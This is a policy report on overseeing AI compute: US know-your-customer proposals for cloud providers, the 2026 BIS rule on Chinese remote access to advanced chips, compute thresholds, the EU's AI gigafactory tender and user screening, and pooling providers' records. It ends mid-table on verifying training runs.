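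The proposal applied to US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which rent raw computing power to customers who run their own software on it. It would have required providers to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and to identify anyone who owned at least 25% of the customer or exercised substantial control over it. Providers would have had to keep these records for two years after the account closed and make their foreign resellers follow the same rules. They would also have had to check every customer to find out which ones were foreign.

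A provider would also have had 15 days to report any transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The department postponed writing a technical definition of such a model, and the executive order's thresholds for training runs and clusters applied until it did.

This would have given the government a source of information about training runs besides the developer, but only for foreign developers. Microsoft, for example, would not have had to report a training run by OpenAI. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have required cluster operators to identify any customer, American or foreign, who rented enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, and to be able to shut down that customer's computing.

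The revocation of Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 removed the basis for the AI reports. President Trump's 2021 order remained in place, so the department could have continued with the identity checks. In May 2026, Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* still described the cloud as "a largely unregulated channel" through which Chinese companies obtained computing power.

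### From chip exports to remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, had long held that renting out computing power is not an export. It said so in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and again in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. But since November 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere. BIS restated this requirement in May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A supplier therefore needed a licence to sell the chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, but the subsidiary could rent the same chips from another company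 there without one.

Chinese companies used this opening on a large scale. Tan writes that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and that Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips through a Japanese cloud company. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites reports that China may have remote access to the equivalent of 670,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would raise its total advanced AI compute by about 60%. This remote compute would be about equal to Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips.

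The new rule took effect on publication, before the public had commented, because it is an interim final rule. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council produced it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) ("super intelligence" is now the government's official term for AI). BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027.

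The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) regulates the chips instead of the rental, so it leaves the old view of cloud services partly intact. A supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they are going to a data center that will provide a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, of which China is the most important. BIS decides each application case by case.

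In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly likely, and the government can infer that awareness when someone deliberately ignores or avoids the facts. A chip seller therefore can't protect itself by not asking who will use a data center. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects sellers and data centers to look into their customers' direct and indirect owners, which amounts to a know-your-customer duty. But a seller that asks properly and receives a false but plausible answer may not have "knowledge."

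If a data center starts to serve such companies above the permitted volume after the chips are delivered, its owner, its operator or whoever makes the transfer must get a licence, even if they took no part in the original sale. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that American chips remain covered by the rule when they are put into a foreign-made server, however small their share of the server's value.

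### How much computing needs a licence

A significant volume means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, or about 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many H100s would supply 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, just short of the EU's threshold of 10^25. They would take more than ten years to reach the 10^26 threshold in the California and New York laws.

The table applies the same arithmetic to the rentals Tan describes and to DayOne Nusajaya, the large Malaysian site whose users are unknown. It counts each of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, as 2.3 H100s.

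| Chips | H100 equivalents | Multiple of the licence line | FLOP in 90 days | FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the line | 760 | 1 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| INF Tech, in Indonesia (2,300 Blackwell chips) | 5,300 | 7 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 6.6 × 10^25 |
| Tencent, through a Japanese provider (15,000 B200s) | 34,000 | 45 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 4.2 × 10^26 |
| All of DayOne Nusajaya, by Epoch AI's forecast | 490,000 | 645 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 6.1 × 10^27 |

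Tan suggests that a single rental like the 2,300 chips rented by INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, may not matter much, because that is enough to fine-tune a frontier model but "orders of magnitude" too few to train one. That is true of the largest training runs, but a run on the same chips could pass the EU's threshold in about eight weeks. Tencent's rental is itself a frontier-scale cluster.

The threshold is low compared with the size of modern data centers. A site with computing power equivalent to 100,000 H100 chips crosses it by renting less than 1% of its capacity to the companies concerned, so large providers abroad will have to check even fairly small customers.

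TPP measures capacity, so the length of the rental does not matter. A Chinese company that rents 10,000 H100s for one day far exceeds the threshold, though it could do only about 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP that day. The rule covers inference as well as training and exempts only commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users of online shops and social media. To use the exemption, a provider needs to know what its customer is running, and companies such as ByteDance both run recommender systems and train language models.

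BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A provider therefore can't stay below the threshold by serving one customer from several connected buildings. This is one way to define a cluster when a training run can span several sites. But ordinary cloud companies link many of their data centers for reasons unrelated to AI training, and may now have to treat them as one. Morrison Foerster suggests that such companies consider keeping computing for Chinese customers separate.

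It is less clear whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all Chinese customers together. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. A data center that rents 100 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese firms would need a licence if the threshold applies to their combined computing power, but not if it applies to each firm separately. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and how computing power is added up to be important subjects for comments.

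### Existing services and the five countries

Data centers that served such customers before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This threat works better on a provider that wants to keep buying American chips than on one that already has all the chips it needs. Morrison Foerster also calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier deployments contestable, so a provider that misses the deadline may have grounds for a legal challenge.

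The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers chips likely to be diverted. Companies headquartered in the United States can receive chips there without a licence, provided that the government receives monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The government threatens to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

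The case of Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, helps explain this caution. US officials suspect the company of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*).

Licence applications and monthly reports should give BIS more information about who receives chips in the five countries. For DayOne Nusajaya, they could provide some of the information that satellite images don't show. They would not cover chips that arrived before the rule unless the site serves Chinese companies and applies for a licence to continue.

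### What the rule does not cover

The rule depends on where a customer has its headquarters, and it doesn't require anyone to report a training run. A Canadian startup could rent 100,000 H100s in Norway and pass 10^26 FLOP in about a month, and neither the startup nor its provider would have to tell BIS. But a provider needs a licence to rent 1,000 chips to a Chinese company that uses them to answer customers' questions. This is reasonable for a rule meant to limit China's access to computing, but it does little to help a regulator learn which developers are training the largest models.

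The rule does not appear to cover data centers inside the United States. Tan explains that selling chips to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if the buyer's parent company is foreign. Of the 35 known sites with at least 100,000 H100e, 33 are in the United States. Tan thinks Chinese companies have mostly preferred data centers elsewhere because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States, but the new rule gives them a reason to reconsider.

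The Remote Access Security Act (RASA) would address this by treating remote access as an export. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. An earlier version had passed the House but stalled in the Senate. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists two Republicans and two Democrats as sponsors of the new Senate text. It was still before a committee when IAPS analysed it in mid-2026, and it will lapse unless it becomes law before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

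The Senate's text covers only IaaS. IAPS objects that a company could avoid it by training on a managed platform, where the provider also supplies the software for building models, and recommends covering such platforms too. The House's definition appears broad enough to include finished software used over the internet, which could give BIS authority over who may use American AI models as well as who may rent the chips. The Commerce Department already restricted access to two of Anthropic's models in June under rules about military and intelligence users, but IAPS finds it unclear how far those rules extend to remote use.

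The Remote Access Security Act (RASA) would give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) authority but would not itself set a threshold or a list of checks. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, advises cloud companies to expect closer checks on customers and documentation of individual transactions. BIS's new powers would concern foreign users, so they would not cover an American developer using an American data center.

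### Objections from industry and abroad

Providers object most to the cost. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is already short of staff to enforce its controls on chip shipments, so Tan expects cloud companies to do most of the checking themselves. That would raise their costs and might lead foreign data centers to buy Chinese chips, which come without such conditions. For now, China can't supply many, because Huawei produces far fewer chips than Nvidia and buyers in China want Huawei's chips too. The objection will become more serious if Chinese production catches up.

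A threshold also limits the cost of checking customers. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, a customer at the licence threshold pays about $13 million a year, enough to justify several days of a lawyer's time. Checks become expensive mainly when a provider has to trace a customer through a chain of resellers, or establish what the customer runs as well as who it is.

The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warns that bills such as RASA could also slow AI development in the United States. Supporters of RASA reply that restricting a chip's sale makes little sense if anyone can rent its computing power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't buy the chips. The supporters' argument is sound, but it only justifies checks on companies already subject to chip controls, and a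 general KYC scheme for AI developers needs a separate justification.

Other governments may resent American rules about the customers of data centers in their countries. China may also retaliate. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths after the United States extended its controls to the subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies. Tan adds that the United States could threaten cloud controls in negotiations only until it imposed them. The November rule has now removed much of that leverage, although BIS can still bargain over individual licences.

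The objection most relevant to oversight concerns intelligence gathering. Cloud companies generally say they don't monitor their customers' work, but they have the technical means to do so, and US law allows the government to collect information from them about foreigners abroad. Chinese developers who rent from American companies are therefore easier to observe than those who use Huawei chips at home. Tan leaves open whether the ability to observe them is worth the risk of supplying them. A government can learn more about training under a rule that lets customers stay and requires reports than under one that drives them away.

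### What changes when there are more providers

A customer turned away by one provider can try another. Suppose each provider has a 90% chance of noticing that a customer has lied about who owns it, and that the checks are independent. With three providers, the chance that at least one accepts the customer is 27%. With 20 providers it is 88%, even though each provider is just as careful. In practice standards also vary, so the outcome depends heavily on the weakest ones. A common minimum standard would help, as would a way for providers to tell one another about refusals.

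Amazon, Google and Microsoft have large legal departments and years of experience with export rules. A newer cloud company may have thousands of chips but only a few people to check customers, and it has more reason to accept a doubtful customer because a single large contract may decide whether it survives. These weaknesses matter less while ownership of chips is so concentrated, because a rule that applied only to the dozen largest providers would still cover most of the world's AI compute. But a customer who wants 3,000 chips instead of 100,000 has far more providers to choose from.

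Resale makes identification harder even when everyone is honest. When Microsoft rents chips from a newer cloud company and then rents them out to others, the newer company can truthfully name Microsoft as its customer without knowing who is training models on the chips. A KYC rule therefore has to place the duty on whoever deals with the final user or require each reseller to pass the name up the chain. The 2024 proposal took the first approach by extending the checks to foreign resellers. The November rule covers "direct or indirect" access, so a data center can't ignore Chinese companies that rent through an intermediary.

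Export controls can reach foreign cloud providers more easily than a national KYC law can. The Commerce Department has little direct authority over a Malaysian cloud company, for example, but that company needs American chips, and BIS can set conditions on their export. As long as most AI chips contain American technology, the number of countries with providers matters less than the number of chip sellers. Export controls work better for excluding customers than for counting them, because BIS learns about a provider's customers mainly through licence applications or investigations.

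### Pooling records across providers

A large user can go unnoticed if it spreads its computing over several providers, even if each provider keeps accurate records. Finding the total requires pooling their records, which none of the rules described above provides for. BIS adds up computing across linked data centers, but two unrelated providers that share a customer would not ordinarily count as linked.

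Pooling providers' records would require a common way to identify customers. The same developer may appear under its own name at one provider and under a subsidiary's at another, so each record would need a code for the customer and one for its ultimate parent. Financial markets already use a 20-character code of this kind, the legal entity identifier. Providers would also need a common unit for computing use, such as chip-hours for each type of chip.

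The rules would also have to prevent double counting. If one company rents 10,000 chips to another, which then rents them to a developer, both companies might report the same chips, so only the company that deals with the final user should count them. The regulator would also need to distinguish training from running finished models, either through the developer's statement or by technical means.

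Banking offers two precedents for deciding who holds the records. Banks report cash transactions above $10,000 to a bureau of the US Treasury, which can add up one person's transactions at different banks. US law also lets banks share information directly with one another when they suspect money laundering, and protects them from lawsuits for doing so. For compute, central reporting is the better model for adding up a customer's use across providers, while direct sharing would be enough for providers to warn one another about customers who gave false names.

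Privacy is a serious objection to central reporting. To find large amounts of computing split into smaller ones, the regulator must collect records well below the level that concerns it, and most of those records will be about customers who never train a large model. Usage data are also commercially sensitive, because a rival or an investor could infer from a sudden rise in a company's chip-hours that a new model is coming. A database covering every large developer would attract foreign spies. The regulator can reduce these risks by collecting only names, owners, chip types and hours, by deleting records after a fixed period, and by banning their use for other purposes. It doesn't need the customer's code or data. Foreign customers may still distrust a database that US agencies could search.

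Sharing customer information among providers creates a competition problem because they compete with one another, and some also compete with their customers. SpaceXAI, for example, both supplies Anthropic and competes with it. If it could also see how much computing Anthropic used at Amazon and Google, it would know a good deal about Anthropic's plans. Cloud companies that saw one another's customer lists could poach customers or find it easier to keep prices high. Central reporting avoids most of this if providers report to the regulator and it shares nothing back, including the totals.

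Even if providers pooled their customer records, each government would have only the records from its own country unless governments agreed to share them. OpenAI already uses sites in the United States and one in the United Arab Emirates, so no single government is sure to receive all the records on a developer, even one that hides nothing.

A regulator could start by requiring anyone who rents more than a set amount of compute to declare its total use at all providers, and making a false declaration an offence. Developers that already notify the European Commission or publish reports in California could list their providers at the same time, and the regulator could then ask each provider to confirm its share. This would involve far fewer records than pooling them from everyone, and would work for developers who are willing to declare their use, including all five with the most compute. It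 would not find developers who stay silent, and finding them is the main reason to pool records from everyone.

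## What publicly funded shared facilities change

Few governments have passed laws requiring compute providers to identify their customers, but a government that helps pay for a cluster can demand such checks by contract. The EU is about to do this at up to seven large projects it calls AI gigafactories. Its tender requires each one to screen all users, including those who come through another cloud company. But the screening is meant to find threats to European interests, and it has no compute threshold. A European startup could therefore rent enough chips at a gigafactory to pass the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold without the screening bringing it to a regulator's attention.

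The gigafactories will be small by American standards. At their minimum full size, all seven together would have 600,000 H100e, about 40% of the capacity of Colossus 2. The new operators and the number of public bodies that share responsibility for them matter more for oversight than the added compute.

### The EU's AI factories and gigafactories

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) is an EU body that buys supercomputers jointly with European governments. It already oversees 19 AI factories and 13 smaller "antennas" in 16 countries, at a cost of €2.6 billion, according to its *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026). Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, says that AI factory funding went to national supercomputing centers and that national governments paid half. The factories give startups and small companies free support.

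The most powerful of them is JUPITER in Germany, with about 24,000 H100 equivalents, just below frontier scale. A single project using the whole machine would need about 122 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, but only 12 to reach 10^25.

Regulation (EU) 2026/150, in force since January 2026, added AI gigafactories to EuroHPC JU's tasks. Private consortia will build and run them. In 2025, EuroHPC JU described them as having more than 100,000 advanced processors each. Its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (July 2026) sets a much lower minimum and splits the projects into two sizes. The table's list of countries comes from Agence Europe.

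| | Medium-scale | Large-scale |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum at opening | 25,000 H100e | 40,000 H100e |
| Minimum after expansion | 75,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e |
| EU purchase of computing time, first phase | €100 million each | €200 million each |
| Further EU purchase, if the next budget allows | up to €400 million each | up to €800 million each |
| Participating countries | Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France, Poland | Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain |

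Another eight countries are contributing money, bringing the total to the 18 signatories listed in the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. National governments must at least match what the EU pays.

News reports often give these minimums as numbers of processors, but the tender sets them in H100 equivalents. Each chip in one of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems counts as 7.26 H100s, so a consortium could open a medium-scale gigafactory with about 3,400 of those chips. The tender also rates new chips higher than Epoch AI does, counting a GB200 as 3.44 H100s rather than about 2.5. By Epoch AI's method, a site that just met the 25,000 minimum with GB200s would have about 18,000 H100e, and a large gigafactory at its full minimum size would have about 73,000. Analysts who add gigafactories to a count of clusters will need to convert the figures first.

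Bidders have a reason to exceed the minimums because the tender awards points for scale, up to a ceiling. If every winner built just enough to earn full marks, the seven projects would open with 410,000 H100e instead of 220,000 and expand to a million, which is still less than Colossus 2 has today.

### The public as a customer

The regulation let the EU and national governments contribute to the cost of the equipment or promise to buy computing time. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that the tender chose the second option. The consortium pays for construction and operation, and public payments begin only once the site is running and continue for five years. The EU's purchases can't exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, so public money would cover up to about a third of that cost if a government matches the EU exactly.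 Lockwood thinks this looks more like a subsidy for private companies than earlier EuroHPC programmes did.

The public share of the chips will be fairly small at first. A medium-scale project gets €200 million from the EU and its national partners in the first phase. At an assumed price of €2 per H100-hour, that buys 100 million hours over five years, or about 9% of what 25,000 H100e could supply. For a large project, the share is about 11%. Ready-made services, such as access to finished models, take up 40% to 50% of the purchased time, so only about a twentieth of a site is left for public users who want to train their own models. Private customers will use the rest of the site, and public authorities will learn less about that use.

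EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) set a deadline of 12 November for bids, with selection in early 2027 and operation within 18 months. On 22 October, the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids three weeks before the original deadline is weak evidence of low interest, since companies tend to file large bids late. EuroHPC JU does not appear to have published a count of bids by 5 December.

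At least two groups had announced plans to bid for an AI gigafactory. Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton are behind a Nordic-Baltic bid (Stan, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, 2026), and a state development bank is steering a bid for Sines in Portugal (The Portugal Brief, *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid*, 2026). Nscale already owns a large site in Portugal, so seven gigafactories may bring fewer than seven new operators.

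### Public computing in other countries

Other governments' programmes differ mainly in who owns the chips. The UK's AI Research Resource is a set of publicly funded machines that researchers and small companies apply to use. Isambard-AI in Bristol, the largest of these machines when it opened in July 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each roughly equal to an H100. A project using the entire machine could pass 10^25 FLOP in about 54 days. Application reviewers would know about such a project before it started.

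The National Science Foundation has led the US National AI Research Resource as a pilot since January 2024. The pilot mainly distributes computing time contributed by federal agencies and companies, and researchers and teachers in the United States apply for it. Successful applicants may get time on a government supercomputer or a commercial cloud. The reviewers then know the purpose of the work, while a separate organisation holds the record of how much computing it used.

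India's AI Mission also relies on private owners. By late 2025 it had signed up providers with about 38,000 chips of various kinds, and it pays part of the bill for approved startups, researchers and public bodies. In 2025 it granted the startup Sarvam use of 4,096 H100s for six months. At 40% utilisation, those chips could supply 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in that time. A public allocation can therefore exceed the EU's threshold, although Sarvam's models may have used much less.

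State-backed projects in the Gulf are far larger and commercial. OpenAI uses a site in the United Arab Emirates with a capacity of about 250,000 H100e. The site belongs to G42, whose investors include an Abu Dhabi state fund. OpenAI got access through a business deal rather than a public application. A foreign regulator who wanted to know what OpenAI runs there would have to ask OpenAI, G42 or the Emirati government. The US government has some influence because the chips need American export licences.

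### How an applicant reaches the chips

Suppose a startup in Tallinn wants to use 2,500 H100-equivalents at a gigafactory for 117 days. That is about 7 million chip-hours, or 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation.

Hazel could apply for computing time bought with public money. Researchers and companies already get time on EuroHPC's supercomputers by answering calls for applications. For gigafactories, EuroHPC JU said in answers published before the tender that each government would manage and allocate its own share. Hazel would have to tell the authority who it is, what it wants to train and how much computing it needs. If a project needs an exceptionally large block of chips, the authority must ask the consortium to set one aside, and the consortium must try to do so. The authority therefore knows in advance about the largest runs on publicly funded time, and afterwards it gets bills for the computing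 delivered.

At the assumed price, however, a medium-scale gigafactory supplies about 20 million public chip-hours a year, half of them for ready-made services. Hazel's request would take 70% of the rest, so most companies that want to train a model of this size will have to pay for the chips themselves.

If Hazel signs a commercial contract with the operator, the operator learns Hazel's name and how many chip-hours it uses. The tender requires a "robust screening mechanism" for access requests but leaves bidders to design it and does not list the documents a customer must provide, so how much Hazel has to say about its owners and purpose could vary between sites. The project's Public Governance Body, which represents the Commission and the national authorities that buy computing time, must approve any access agreement with a non-EU organisation that might raise concerns about the EU's interests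 or security. Hazel is Estonian, so the body would not have to approve its contract.

Hazel could also rent from a large cloud company that has leased part of the site. Such a company is called an anchor customer in the tender because its long contract gives the consortium a steady income. If Alder, the invented cloud company, has leased 10,000 H100e and Hazel uses a quarter of them, the operator's ordinary accounts record all 10,000 as used by Alder. Alder knows about Hazel, but the operator finds out only if the screening works as the tender intends.

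| | Public allocation | Contract with the operator | Service through an anchor customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the user's identity | Public authority and operator | Operator | Anchor customer, and the operator through screening |
| Who knows the purpose | Public authority, from the application | Operator, if it asks | Anchor customer, if it asks |
| Who knows the amount of compute | Public authority and operator | Operator | Anchor customer |
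| Outside approval | Public authority | Governance body, for some foreign users | Governance body, for some foreign users |

The public column assumes that an authority allocates the computing time itself. Under the contract terms EuroHPC JU outlined in June, public buyers could also resell their time. An authority that sold its share to a company and let that company find the users would know no more about Hazel than any other wholesaler.

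The type of service also affects what an operator learns. When expert users get almost direct control of the chips, the operator manages accounts and measures use but sees little of the work. On a managed development platform, the operator also supplies the tools that record experiments and store models. For ready-made services, the operator hosts the models itself, so it knows what is running.

Hazel could also combine these routes, for example by pre-training a model with publicly funded computing time and finishing it on chips rented from Alder. Neither the public authority nor Alder would then see the total computing used. The same could happen within the public system, because 18 governments could each allocate time at several sites.

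### Anchor customers and a "global user base"

In June, EuroHPC JU told potential bidders that users could come only from "like-minded countries", meaning those whose companies may join a consortium, but warned that the details were preliminary. The July tender describes gigafactories as "open to a global user base", subject to screening. The change gives consortia more potential customers and leaves more decisions to the screeners.

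Open Future, a European think tank, objects to the terms for anchor customers. The tender lets global cloud companies keep "operational autonomy" over their part of a site and the services they sell there. Those services "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty" that apply to the rest of the site, such as keeping data in the EU. Open Future argues that the companies most able to use a gigafactory's full capacity are those whose dominance Europe wants to reduce.

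This is a good argument about sovereignty, but the exemption doesn't extend to screening. EuroHPC JU states that the duty to screen and supervise end users covers the entire facility "without exception", specifically including capacity that anchor customers manage or sell. As written, this is stricter than most existing rules for private clouds.

The operator will depend on the anchor customer to identify its users. The customer handles their data and accounts, and it has commercial reasons to hide their names from an operator that may compete for them. An operator could ask for the name of every user, a list of those above a certain size, or only a promise that the anchor customer has done its own checks. The tender doesn't specify which. A promise would leave the operator and the governance body with no independent evidence of who was training models at the site.

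How much this matters depends on who uses the gigafactories. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose?* (2025) found that only leading AI laboratories such as OpenAI, xAI and Google could generate the very large workloads that gigafactories are meant to attract. It counted one such laboratory in Europe, Mistral, and concluded that gigafactories were highly unlikely to rely on a single laboratory. It favoured serving many smaller clients. In that case the operator would deal directly with most users, and few of them would come near a compute threshold.

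But the Commission's impact assessment for the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, cited by Open Future, found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google often lease new data center capacity in Europe because their contracts give the owners a faster return. Microsoft already uses Nscale's site in Portugal. The tender also asks bidders for evidence of committed customers, which is easier to get from large cloud companies than from hundreds of startups. Consortia are supposed to broaden their customer base over time, so they should depend most on anchor customers in the first few years.

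### What one tenant could train

The table shows how long a tenant would need to reach each threshold at the tender's minimum sizes. It uses the tender's H100-equivalent figures without adjustment and assumes 40% utilisation.

| Site | Tenant's share | H100e | Days to 10^25 FLOP | Days to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, at opening | All | 25,000 | 12 | 117 |
| Medium, at opening | One tenth | 2,500 | 117 | 1,170 |
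| Large, at opening | All | 40,000 | 7 | 73 |
| Large, at opening | One tenth | 4,000 | 73 | 730 |
| Medium, expanded | All | 75,000 | 4 | 39 |
| Medium, expanded | One tenth | 7,500 | 39 | 390 |
| Large, expanded | All | 100,000 | 3 | 29 |
| Large, expanded | One tenth | 10,000 | 29 | 290 |

The tender sets its minimums in H100-equivalents (H100e), so reading them as numbers of modern chips overstates these speeds. One tenant using all of the 25,000 H100e required at the medium-scale site would take 117 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. It would take 47 days if the site had 25,000 chips worth 2.5 H100s each. A tenant with a tenth of the required capacity would need more than three years, by which time the model would be long out of date.

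Sharing a site therefore protects fairly well against unnoticed training runs of 10^26 FLOP, at least at first. A developer needs most of a site to train at that scale in a few months, and both the operator and the other customers would notice. However, an anchor customer that leases most of a site could still give all of that capacity to one developer.

Sharing makes much less difference at the EU's own threshold of 10^25 FLOP. At every size in the table, a tenant with a tenth of the chips passes that threshold within four months. An expanded large gigafactory could have ten such tenants at once, each able to finish a run of that size every month. If they all did so, the site would produce more than 120 models a year above the threshold. The actual number will be lower because much of the capacity will go to experiments and to running finished models.

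The tender also allows a consortium to spread a gigafactory over several locations, even in different countries, if it runs them as one facility. One of its examples has 75,000 chips in one country and 50,000 in another. In multi-country projects, the smaller sites must have very fast fibre connections to the main one. EuroHPC JU evaluates the whole project as a unit, which is a sensible way to count linked clusters. A training run on a multi-country project could use chips under two national authorities.

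### What public money adds to oversight

Public funding would give the EU a checked record of each gigafactory's size, which it lacks for private clusters. Bidders must state the type and number of their chips. A gigafactory can open only after it passes a technical audit, and EuroHPC JU will audit it again when it expands. For most large private sites, outsiders can only estimate the number of chips. The contract terms outlined in June would also bar a consortium from moving its chips elsewhere without EuroHPC JU's agreement, which would make smuggling harder.

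Ownership would be clearer too. Each project needs a coordinator controlled from within the EU, and the Public Governance Body must approve major changes of ownership. A site like DayOne Nusajaya, whose chips have no publicly known owner, could not qualify. The governance body will also regularly monitor what types of users a site has and how the operator screens them, and it can suggest further measures. Logs and other operational data must stay in the EU, where European authorities can more easily demand them.

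The timing of payments gives public buyers further influence. The EU has committed €1 billion to the first phase and expects to decide on up to €4 billion more under its next long-term budget. A consortium that wants the second payment has a reason to cooperate in the meantime.

The number of organisations involved partly offsets these advantages, because it is less clear which one a regulator should contact than it is with a private cloud. The consortium builds the site, a hosting entity runs it, and a coordinator leads the project. National authorities allocate their own computing time, EuroHPC JU manages the contracts, the governance body approves some foreign users, and anchor customers deal with their own clients. If a developer gave a false name to an anchor customer, several of these organisations could reasonably believe that another was responsible for checking it.

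Some operators will also be new to work on this scale. To qualify, a consortium needs to have built and operated a facility of only 5 megawatts in the past three years, while a full-size gigafactory must support at least 120 or 150 megawatts. Large cloud companies have more experience in checking customers, so a consortium might sensibly leave these checks to its anchor customer, but that would weaken the independent check.

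Governments also have an interest in keeping the chips busy, since an empty gigafactory would be embarrassing. Under the planned terms, the governance body that approves risky foreign users would also monitor the project's finances, so its members might hesitate to reject a customer who would keep a struggling site open. With one representative from the Commission and one from each national authority, the body could have as few as two members at a site with a single national buyer.

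The Commission has a further conflict of interest because it promotes the gigafactories, helps fund them and enforces the AI Act against developers who may use them. The overlap could help oversight if the Commission's representative on a governance body told the AI Office about a very large user. It could also make the Commission reluctant to restrict one of the gigafactories' best customers.

User screening counts for little in choosing the winning bids. It is one of several items under quality of service, which carries 15 of the 100 technical points and, after the other weightings, 3% of a bid's final score. The number of chips accounts for 12.5%. Bids must reach a minimum mark for quality of service, but a consortium that wants to win has more reason to add chips than to design a better screening process.

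The programme's net effect on oversight depends on whether private companies would build the same sites without it. If they would, public funding adds audits, clearer ownership and some control over users at a modest cost. If they would not, the programme adds several providers that can each host training runs above the EU's threshold. The first case seems more likely for consortia that already have large customers, and the second where public purchases persuade hesitant investors.

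### American chips and European control

The gigafactories will probably depend on American chips. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies, according to Quartz (2026). In June, EuroHPC JU said that consortia using American processors would have to follow US restrictions on their use. Those restrictions now include the November rule on remote access, so operators will have to check their customers' parent companies even if their European contracts don't require it.

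The tender also requires consortia to protect their sites from unauthorised access under foreign laws. If American officials asked for customer records as a condition of supplying more chips, an operator could find it hard to satisfy both that condition and the tender. A European regulator might benefit indirectly, since the operator would have to collect those records.

### Whether the contracts require reports of large runs

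The tender's screening rule is a form of know-your-customer (KYC) check, and it covers more of each site than the publicly funded part. Its main weakness is that it doesn't define an adequate check. The tender is much more precise about how officials decide whether foreigners control the consortium's coordinator. They examine every layer of ownership, special voting rights, the make-up of the board, and commercial and financial ties. Operators could apply the same test to their largest customers.

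The tender's conditions on user access don't set a compute threshold or require operators to report large training runs. Gigafactories must comply with the AI Act, but its notification duty applies only to developers. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act doesn't yet bind anyone. The contracts for individual gigafactories could still set a threshold or require reporting. A draft hosting agreement that EuroHPC JU (2022) prepared for its mid-range supercomputers had separate sections on security and on allocating access time, where such a clause would fit naturally.

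A short reporting clause could require the operator to tell the governance body and the AI Office which users exceed 7 million H100-hours in a year, enough to reach the EU's threshold. Anchor customers would have to report their own users' hours to the operator at a lower threshold, so that the operator could add up the computing each user obtained by different routes. The AI Office could then compare the names with the notices it receives from developers. Some users would be running finished models instead of training new ones, but there would be few to check, because a gigafactory with 25,000 H100e can supply 219 million chip-hours a year, enough for at most 31 users to exceed 7 million each.

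## How training runs can be monitored and verified across many sites

Reported chip-hours show the most a customer could have computed, but not whether the chips trained a model. Providers could often tell from data they already collect. In tests published in 2026, researchers identified training with 97% to 98% accuracy, though only on single chips and small servers. Physical inspections lose the most effectiveness as the number of sites grows. If one site hosts an undeclared run and inspectors visit five sites at random, they find it 50% of the time if there are 10 sites but only 5% of the time if there are 100.

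### Five tasks

Checking a training run involves five tasks, and different organisations hold the evidence for each.

| Task | Who holds the evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Know that a site exists | Satellite companies, permit offices, electricity companies | In use for large sites |
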